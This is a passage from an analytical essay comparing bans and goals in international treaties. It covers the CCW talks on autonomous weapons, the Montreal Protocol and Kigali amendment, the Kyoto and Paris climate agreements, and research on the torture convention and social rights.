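| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
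| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported another one, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (Løvold, 2026). A government could join these large majorities without wanting a treaty, because the resolutions mostly asked for reports, consultations and faster progress in Geneva.

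In 2023 CCW members gave the expert group until 2026 to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group could therefore discuss what a future agreement would contain without deciding whether it would be binding. This approach worked, and the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Even Russia and the United States, therefore, did not block it.

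Supporters wanted to turn those elements into a treaty immediately. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW members. At a meeting in New York later in September, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the group's report "not the ceiling, it is the floor". Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told the same meeting that states needed assurance that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that cosponsored the meeting, describes it in *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026).

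Before the November review conference, a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The talks ran past their Friday deadline into Saturday morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

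The draft final document approved by delegates gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to do this. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), members will decide only after the drafting whether the result should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any member will then be able to block a binding protocol, as they could in November. The Swiss conference president, Julien Thöni, still called the decision a "significant step forward", since consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate.

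Campaigners were much less pleased. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained that the weaker mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, blamed the consensus rule and urged governments to "take the issue elsewhere".

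### The case against a new treaty

Russia argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid indiscriminate attacks and require commanders to take precautions to protect civilians, whatever weapon they use. JURIST reports that Russia also wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms at the conference. Its military policy, which dates from 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot.

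American officials also argued in earlier talks that automation could save civilians. A machine doesn't panic or fire in revenge, and it could call off an attack if it recognised a school bus. A treaty written too early might rule out such improvements, and it might bind only the countries that would have used the weapons carefully anyway.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing laws assume a person decides whether to attack. When a commander launches a drone that picks its own target an hour later, it is unclear how the commander can judge whether the attack is lawful, or who should be held responsible for a mistake.

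The argument that the law already covers these weapons works quite well against the narrowest proposed ban, which would largely repeat existing law. It works less well against detailed limits on targets, places and times, which existing law leaves vague. It also doesn't explain why Russia objected to the word "negotiate", since Russia could have negotiated and then blocked any text it disliked. More likely, neither Russia nor the United States wants to give up options while the technology is still changing. Russia is also using drones on a large scale in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is much more useful.

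### Would a separate treaty work?

The consensus rule hurt the campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons, but it can't fully explain the results, because governments agreed to ban blinding lasers under the same rule. Blinding lasers were less useful than either of the other weapons, and the ban left almost all other military lasers unrestricted. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the weapons' military value from that of the narrow wording. The two are also connected, because diplomats can more easily write a narrow ban when armies place little value on the weapons it covers.

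If governments follow Tegmark's advice, they can probably get a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the conference, but JURIST reports that the 98 include states that were merely open to negotiating one. That is fewer states than signed the landmine ban, but slightly more than signed the cluster munitions ban. A treaty negotiated by majority vote could also forbid more than Russia would accept in Geneva.

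A ban on autonomous weapons would probably do less to restrain countries outside it than the landmine ban did. Landmines had little value to most armies by the 1990s, while autonomous weapons are becoming more valuable each year. If the United States, Russia and China all stayed out, most of the leading developers of military AI would be free to continue their work. Members that bordered one of those countries might leave for the same reasons that Finland and Poland left the landmine ban.

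Autonomous weapons would also be harder to define than landmines. Anyone who digs up an antipersonnel mine can see what it is, and photographs of mines and the people they injured did much to create the stigma. But the same drone might let its pilot choose every target one day and, after a software update, choose its own the next. Inspectors might not be able to tell from its wreckage which it had done. Checking would mean examining the software and records of an army's newest weapons, which are the kind of military secrets that Coe and Vaynman expect governments to protect. Without that access, a government accused of breaking the ban could say that a soldier had chosen the target.

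## Ozone and climate

Gases that damage the ozone layer are much easier to monitor than the software in a drone. They end up in the air, where scientists can measure them without the responsible government's permission. Greenhouse gases spread through the same air, but governments have nearly eliminated the ozone-damaging gases while greenhouse gas emissions remain close to their record high. Since the ozone rules are mostly bans and the climate rules are mostly goals, this contrast looks like good evidence that bans work better.

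### How the Montreal Protocol works

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to this ozone and release chlorine that destroys it. Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985 that committed them to little beyond research. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

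The Montreal Protocol lists the chemicals it controls and sets dates by which each member must cut its production and consumption of them. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records without counting the refrigerators that use the chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol began as a set of ceilings on five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals for putting out fires. Rich members had to halve their CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and freeze their halons. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The protocol now covers nearly 100 ozone-damaging chemicals.

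Adding a chemical to the list takes an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it. But with a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing members, they can tighten the limits on a listed chemical. The new limits bind all members, including those that voted against them. In practice members have decided by consensus, though the possibility of losing a vote may have discouraged obstruction, as Rutherford thinks it did in the landmine talks.

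Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to make the original cuts, and had until 2010 to end their use of CFCs. The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, which uses rich members' money to pay developing members' extra costs, such as converting a refrigerator factory. According to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Expanding the Watch*, an executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects. China and India had refused to join without such help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

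Members may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, or import products from them that contain those chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member can be exempted from these limits if it shows that it follows the treaty's rules.

### How well it has worked

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the European Union and a few others bring the total to 198 members. They have phased out 99.5 percent of the listed ozone-damaging substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office. Since about 2000, the level of these substances in the air high above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific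 assessment, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists at the American agencies NOAA (2026) and NASA attribute its size to unusual weather and still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. They estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-damaging chemicals were still at their peak levels.

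Under a large exception to the ban, companies may still make these chemicals to use as ingredients for other chemicals (feedstocks). Governments allowed this because they assumed only about 0.5 percent would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that much more escapes. They project losses of about 3.6 percent of production through 2100, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration.

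### Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. Months before the treaty was finished, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted them. The Clinton administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave.

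A 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol for the whole first commitment period met their targets, although nine did so only by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. This record is misleading because emissions in Russia and much of Eastern Europe had collapsed along with Soviet industry before the treaty was written, so their targets required almost nothing.

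The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that each country chooses for itself. Its members share a goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to achieve what they pledged. Almost every country joined, so the Paris goal attracted about as many countries as the Montreal ban.

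It has done much worse at changing what countries do. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) covers the UN Environment Programme's latest report comparing pledges with what the temperature goal requires. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before. Warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do. To limit the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and bring warming back down by 2100, they would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Their pledges, if all kept, would cut emissions by only 11 to 15 percent. The shortfall in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year, according to UNEP's text as reposted in the blog Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

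The Paris Agreement may still have achieved something. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015, and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the November 2026 climate summit, credits the agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, on some projections, to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their current plans. But the 4°C projections were at the high end. Solar and wind power have also spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, and nobody knows how much of that would have happened without the agreement.

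The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, the framework treaty under which governments negotiated both Kyoto and Paris. The United States was still a member of the Montreal Protocol in November 2026, so for this one powerful country, the ban has been more durable than the goal.

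The 2026 summit, in Antalya, Turkey, ended without agreement on its main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft that had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, published by the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) put most of the blame on the EU for insisting on the words "transition away from fossil fuels". Many developing countries also wanted more money.

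A commitment to stop using fossil fuels is the closest equivalent in the climate talks to the ban on CFCs. It divided governments that had long accepted a shared temperature goal, which is some evidence against the view that bans are easier to agree on than shared goals.

### What the treaties were worth to the United States

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein argues that the main reason the United States led on ozone and refused Kyoto was that its government expected very different costs and benefits. He uses official American estimates from around 1987 for ozone, and estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for climate:

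| Policy | Benefits to the US ($ billion) | Costs to the US ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| Same CFC cuts by the US alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

Each dollar spent on the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $170 in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, while each dollar spent on the Kyoto Protocol would bring about four cents. The figures use dollars from different years, but the gap between the two treaties is far too large for that to matter.

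These are forecasts, and the climate one is especially doubtful. Economists have since greatly raised their estimates of the damage from warming. Another reason Kyoto's benefits looked small is that it left developing countries free to emit more. But to explain what the American government did, its beliefs at the time matter more than whether they were right.

The second row shows that the United States expected to gain enormously from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no reason to wait for others. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. This is the selection effect again. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found further evidence of it in a 1997 study, which showed that many countries had made large cuts in CFC emissions before the protocol required any.

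But cost estimates can't be the full explanation. People in Britain and France got skin cancer too, yet both governments resisted deep cuts until shortly before the treaty, largely to protect their chemical companies.

There were few of those companies, which helped once they changed their minds. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell the more expensive replacements to the same customers. Coal companies can't expect to do the same, and fossil fuels still supply about 80 percent of the world's energy.

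The availability of substitutes only partly explains why governments banned CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, points out in *Ozone Diplomacy* that many uses of CFCs had no substitute in 1987, and that the treaty gave companies a reason to invent them. Electronics firms, for instance, had considered CFCs essential for cleaning circuit boards, then found that they could use water or skip the cleaning. The 1987 agreement to halve CFCs led to substitutes, which made it much easier to agree in 1990 to eliminate them entirely.

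### Trade limits and the tipping point

A country that stayed out of the treaty would still benefit from a repaired ozone layer, and could sell cheap CFC refrigerators to everyone else. The economist Scott Barrett, whose early doubts about the treaty Downs and colleagues cite, judges it more favorably in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that the trade limits solved this problem by making it costly to stay out, as long as enough other countries had joined.

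Suppose 100 identical countries can each join a treaty. Joining costs a country 10, because it must buy more expensive equipment. Each country that joins produces a benefit of 0.5 for every country, including itself. If all 100 join, each gains 50 and pays 10. But a country deciding by itself pays 10 to get an extra 0.5, a net cost of 9.5, so it stays out regardless of what the others do.

Now suppose that members do not trade with non-members, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 0.2. If *n* of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that stays out loses its trade with those *n* members, which costs it 0.2*n*. A country that joins loses its trade with the 99 − *n* non-members, so joining costs 9.5 + 0.2(99 − *n*).

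| Other countries that have joined | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.0 | 25.3 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| 74 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 90 | 18.0 | 11.3 |

Once the treaty had 74 members, each outsider would do better to join, until everyone had. With fewer members, each would do better to leave, and the treaty would collapse.

The difficulty is getting to 74. One solution is for the treaty to take effect only once enough countries have ratified it, so that no country is worse off for joining early. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A fund that paid half the cost of joining would also help, lowering the tipping point in the example to 61. Some proposals for AI agreements would likewise share the benefits of AI with states that accept limits.

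The historical record fits Barrett's argument fairly well. South Korea was expanding its CFC production in the late 1980s, but joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, partly because it feared losing export markets. It is harder to say how many countries would have joined anyway once the fund existed and substitutes were getting cheaper.

The example works the same way whether members have to cut CFCs to zero or by half. The form of the rule does matter at the border, because a customs officer can recognise a drum of CFCs or a refrigerator that contains them, while nearly everything countries trade takes some fossil fuel to make. The EU is trying something similar for climate by charging for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. Chatterjee and Kung list the charge among the developing countries' grievances at Antalya.

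### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

Since 2010, the treaty has barred members from making CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, for almost any purpose that would release it into the air. In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that its level in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 25 percent, or 13,000 tonnes a year, after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. The pattern suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

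The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then, the Chinese government had inspected factories and closed some illegal producers. Emissions dropped quickly, and by 2019 both global and Chinese emissions were back to about their levels before the cheating.

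This outcome is better than under most of the weapons bans, where exposing a violation often did not end it. But China's government had little reason to protect a few small foam businesses, and the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay it $150 million to end CFC production. A government that had ordered the production might have reacted more like Russia did when the United States accused it of building a banned missile.

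Detection was also slower than one might expect under a total ban, because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking more than 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. Although finding one new tonne would in principle prove a violation, scientists had to show that emissions were higher than the leaks could explain. This made monitoring the ban much like monitoring a ceiling. Scientists were lucky to have stations downwind of the factories, since large parts of the world have none.

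At their November 2026 meeting, members discussed adding monitoring stations in regions with poor coverage but could not agree on how to run them. They also failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

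Members are now dealing with a similar discrepancy over HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. Scientists find more of it in the air than they would expect from governments' reports. At the November meeting, members encouraged one another to share their data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

### Kigali: the same machinery without a zero

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. They kept the protocol's scheduled cuts, later start for developing countries and fund, but did not aim to eliminate HFCs. Members have to cut HFCs by 80 or 85 percent, rich countries by 2036 and developing countries by 2045 or 2047.

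So far Kigali is not doing noticeably worse than the earlier ozone rules, which suggests that the focal point at zero was not what made those rules succeed. Members agreed in November 2026 on money for the fund, after negotiations that allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) describes. allAfrica also reports that 176 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment by the middle of that month. They include China, India and the United States. The Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary briefing, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

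Trade limits cannot explain much of this either, since the ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not start until 2033. Some governments may have joined early because they expected the ban, but cheaper substitutes, help from the fund and support from the chemical companies that sell the substitutes probably mattered more.

Kigali and Kyoto can be compared on the same gases, because HFCs were also among the six gases that Kyoto covered. Under Kyoto, countries could meet their targets by cutting whichever gases they liked, and in 2016 HFC use was still growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. The Secretariat argues in its briefing that limiting production and consumption suited HFCs better than controlling emissions, as the climate treaties did. The Secretariat has an obvious interest in saying so, and substitutes were much better in 2016 than in 1997. Still, governments can regulate a few chemical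 companies more easily than everyone who owns an air conditioner. Limiting a particular product at the factory has this advantage whether the limit is zero or 15 percent.

Kigali's good start doesn't show that the agreement will last. For most developing countries, the first target was only a freeze in 2024, and their allowances depend partly on how much HFC they used from 2020 to 2022, which gave companies a reason to make and buy more in those years. These countries have to cut HFCs only 10 percent by 2029, 30 percent by 2035 and 50 percent by 2040, while demand for air conditioning grows rapidly.

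Paying for those cuts is already causing disputes. The treaty's expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. After bargaining past midnight, members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

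## Human rights: the ban on torture and the promise of social rights

Human rights treaties have no trade limits like those in the ozone regime, and their members rarely punish one another for violations. Outside pressure is therefore weak for both bans and goals, which makes human rights useful for comparing the two.

Under the United Nations' 1984 *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture. It specifically rules out war, political instability and other emergencies as excuses. The Committee against Torture, the expert panel that monitors the convention, considers the prohibition absolute.

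The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 covers rights including work, food, housing, health and education. Each member promises to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards "achieving progressively" the full realization of these rights. A poor country with few hospitals can comply if it does what it can to build more. A few duties apply immediately, such as a ban on discrimination, but most of the covenant sets positive goals.

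The torture convention also contains something close to a goal. Members must take "effective legislative, administrative, judicial or other measures" to prevent torture, which in practice means training the police, investigating complaints and prosecuting torturers. In the committee's view, a government whose measures fail to end torture must revise them or adopt better ones. This open-ended duty to achieve a result is much like the duties in the social covenant, except that the convention makes no allowance for a lack of money.

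### Who has joined

The torture convention and the social covenant have almost the same number of members. The figures below, for 30 April 2026, come from the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

| Treaty | Year | Main content | Members | Large countries outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convention against Torture | 1984 | Ban, with duties to prevent | 176 | India |
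| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 1966 | Mostly limits on governments | 175 | China |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 1966 | Mostly goals | 173 | United States |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1989 | Many goals, some bans | 196 | United States |

The fairest comparison is probably between the two covenants. The UN had planned a single treaty for all these rights, but in 1952 the General Assembly decided to split it, largely because Western governments thought states could guarantee civil rights at once but social rights only gradually. The two treaties opened for signature on the same day and took effect within three months of each other. Sixty years after they opened, one has two more member states than the other.

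The great powers don't favour bans over social rights either. China has signed the civil covenant without ratifying it, and the United States has done the same with the social covenant. India signed the torture convention in 1997 but has still not ratified it.

The Convention on the Rights of the Child fits the common view least well. It requires governments to make primary school free and compulsory, reduce child deaths and provide health care, again within their available resources. By 2001 it had 191 members, while the torture convention, which is five years older, had 124. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the children's convention. American opponents mostly object that it would weaken parents' authority, but for years its ban on executing people for crimes they committed as children was also an obstacle, because some American states carried out such executions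 until the Supreme Court stopped them in 2005.

So for human rights, there is no sign that bans attract more states than goals. The goals may be popular only because a government can promise gradual progress with no deadline and then change nothing, but governments may also join the torture ban without changing much. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) report that autocracies with a record of violating human rights are more likely to sign and ratify human rights agreements, and that joining has at best a small effect on how they behave. In earlier work, they suggested that a dictator may sign the torture convention to show opponents how determined the regime is to stay in power, because signing would make its leaders easier to prosecute if they lost power.

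### Does joining the torture convention reduce torture?

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) was one of the first studies to test this with data from most of the world. It covered 166 countries and five kinds of rights. For torture, Hathaway used the US State Department's annual human rights reports from 1985 to 1998 to grade each country for each year. A 1 meant no reported torture and at most isolated beatings by officers who were then disciplined. A 3 meant "some" or "occasional" incidents of torture, and a 5 meant torture was "widespread" or "routine". A second researcher regraded a fifth of the reports as a check, and the two sets of grades mostly matched.

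She first compared simple averages. Members of the torture convention averaged 2.70 and non-members 2.76, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Countries that had also agreed to let other members file complaints against them did much better, averaging 2.06 against 2.85 for the rest.

These averages can't separate the treaty's effect from the kind of country that joins. Hathaway therefore adjusted for wars, wealth, population, democracy and several other factors, including each country's grade in the previous year. The apparent benefit of accepting complaints disappeared, which suggests that the governments accepting them were mostly those that already had good records. Countries that had been in the torture convention for longer had worse grades than expected. When she also adjusted for lasting differences between countries, that result was no longer statistically significant.

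Hathaway did not conclude that the convention causes torture. Governments that torture may be more eager to join, or monitors may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined. But she thought treaties could sometimes do harm, because a government under pressure to change its conduct can ratify a treaty instead and get credit for it. Across the treaties she studied, she found some evidence of better practice after ratification, but only among full democracies.

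In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) argued that researchers should look for enforcement of these treaties inside each country, where people have reason to enforce them, rather than from other governments, which have little. Ratification can put an issue on the national agenda, give judges a rule to apply, and give citizens a promise to organize around. Simmons expected little effect in stable democracies, where people already have most of these rights, or in stable dictatorships, where demanding them is too dangerous. She expected the largest effect in the many countries that are neither.

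Her statistics broadly supported this. Ratification was associated with less torture, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She also used case studies, including the campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel, to check whether the process worked as she described.

Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, ratified the torture convention in 1988 and presumably saw little risk in it. Ten years later, British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant. Britain's highest court ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. Britain eventually sent him home because of his health, but Chilean courts pursued him until he died. A study that compared how Chile's police behaved in 1987 and 1990 would have missed these later events.

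Simmons also ran an experiment, described in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012). She asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. A randomly chosen half also read that the torture convention outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. In both countries, knowing about the commitment made people more inclined to hold their government to it. This is good evidence for one step in her argument, though saying in a survey that the government should obey a treaty is much easier than organizing a protest.

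In *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Hill tried another way to address the selection effect. He matched countries that had joined a treaty with similar countries that had not. Members of the torture convention still had worse records, while members of the UN convention on discrimination against women had better ones. The women's convention combines a ban on discrimination with many positive duties, so Hill's results do not support the idea that purer bans work better. However, matching can only account for differences researchers can measure, which excludes a government's private intentions.

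### Stricter reports

All these studies rely on reports that monitors wrote over many years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the monitors had become stricter and better informed, and that this had hidden real improvement.

Suppose a country's police tortured 1,000 people in 1985 and monitors learned of 10 percent of the cases. In 2005, the police tortured 400 people and monitors learned of 25 percent of the cases. The monitors reported 100 cases in both years, so the country got the same grade even though torture had fallen by 60 percent.

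Stricter reporting over time could easily make a treaty look useless or harmful. Hardly any country had joined the torture convention in 1985, and more than 100 had joined by 1998, so most years of membership came when reporting was stricter. Hathaway's calculations included a general trend over time, which should have removed some of the problem, but probably not all of it if standards rose faster in some years than in others.

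Fariss combined 13 existing data sets. Some were grades based on annual reports, while others were records of specific events such as mass killings, which researchers can update when new evidence appears. He assumed that the standard for recording those events had stayed the same, and used them to estimate how much stricter the annual reports had become. The corrected scores show that respect for human rights improved over several decades. His follow-up, *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), found that ratifying human rights treaties was associated with better practice once the scores were corrected for changing standards.

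In 2018, David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the method by replacing all the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers. Fariss's model still produced the same improving trend, so the trend came from the data on mass killings. When they dropped the assumption that the standard for recording mass killings had stayed constant, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied that their critique contained many factual errors and little evidence that standards had not changed.

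He is probably right that monitors have become stricter, since they now have far more sources than they did in the 1980s. But the criticism is serious for torture specifically, because governments may have committed fewer massacres after the Cold War while their police beat suspects as often as before. The corrected scores make it hard to argue from the older studies that the torture convention failed, but they do not show that it worked.

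More recently, Jaffal, Khater and colleagues (2025) found a persistent gap between ratifying the convention and preventing torture, and noted that the committee's recommendations are not binding. They want governments to write the recommendations into national law and follow up on them.

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) compares 16 countries over 30 years. It finds that safeguards in the first hours of detention, such as telling the prisoner's family and providing a lawyer, did the most to prevent torture, and that what police did in practice mattered more than what the law required. These safeguards take staff and money, so the ban is hardest to keep for a poor country whose police rely on confessions because they have no other way to solve crimes.

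### Measuring progress on social rights

There is much less research on whether the social covenant works, partly because compliance with a duty to make progress is harder to define, and breaches cannot be counted the way incidents of torture can. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009) counts a state as violating the torture convention if there is at least one reported incident of state-sponsored torture in the period it examines, and as a systematic violator if there are at least 50.

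One solution is to judge countries by what others with similar incomes have achieved. The economists Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Terra Lawson-Remer and Susan Randolph did this in an index of social and economic rights. A poor country with 85 percent of its children in school can score higher than a rich one with 95 percent, if no equally poor country has done better. This is a sensible way to measure progress "within available resources", but it does not show whether a treaty caused the progress.

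In a 2009 study in *The Lancet*, Alexis Palmer and colleagues compared 170 countries to see whether human rights treaties affected health. They found no consistent relationship between ratifying the treaties and measures such as HIV infection, deaths of mothers and young children, and child labour. This result is about as discouraging as Hathaway's for torture, and it is open to the same objection, because countries with worse health may have had more reason to join.

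Simmons is more optimistic here as well. She found that ratification improved both children's and women's rights by several measures. Her measures included immunization and child labour for children's rights, and girls' schooling and access to reproductive health care for women's rights. Readers who find her evidence on torture convincing therefore have reason to think that treaties can advance positive goals too.

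The effect of the Convention on the Rights of the Child is now almost impossible to test properly. The share of children who die before the age of five has fallen by more than half since 1990, but vaccines and economic growth would have saved many children without the convention. The convention also has 196 members, so hardly any countries are left for comparison.

Raw compliance figures overstate how well weapons bans work, but they may understate how well the torture ban works, because any country with a police force can torture. If one incident in a police station counts as a breach, nearly every large country will break the ban at some point, including countries that try hard to prevent it.

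### The highest rank in international law

The strongest evidence in favour of bans comes from peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*. States can normally agree to almost anything in a treaty, but they cannot agree to override one of these norms. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines a peremptory norm in its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) as one "from which no derogation is permitted" and which only a later norm of the same rank can change.

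If two governments signed a treaty to exchange prisoners to be tortured, the treaty would be void from the start, because the ban on torture is a peremptory norm. A state cannot escape such a norm by entering a reservation, by having objected to it from the beginning, or by pleading that it had no choice. Any other state can hold a violator responsible, including states whose own citizens were not harmed. A norm gains this status only if a "very large and representative majority" of states accepts that it allows no exceptions, but not every state has to agree.

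The Commission attached a list of eight examples:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

Six of the eight are worded as prohibitions. The basic rules of humanitarian law, which govern conduct in war, are also mostly bans, such as the ban on attacking civilians, though they require armies to care for the wounded. Self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status, is the only entry that is not mainly a ban. Education, health and food are not on the list, even though nearly every state has accepted duties to provide them.

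The entry on self-determination also caused the most trouble when the text reached the UN General Assembly in 2022. Tladi, who had led the Commission's work on the text, reports in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms* (2024) that several governments objected to the list, mainly because it included self-determination. Australia drafted a compromise that did not mention the list, and diplomats circulated it under a procedure in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. China, Russia, Morocco and Cameroon objected, and the Assembly postponed the matter for a year. The General Assembly's draft resolution of November 2023, *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)*, merely took note of the Commission's conclusions and list.

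Tladi observes that all four objectors faced accusations of breaking norms on the list, including self-determination. Morocco, for example, controls most of Western Sahara, where an independence movement claims that right. These governments may have cared more about particular territories than about whether the norm was a ban, so their objections don't necessarily show that governments give their strongest commitments to bans and argue about everything else.

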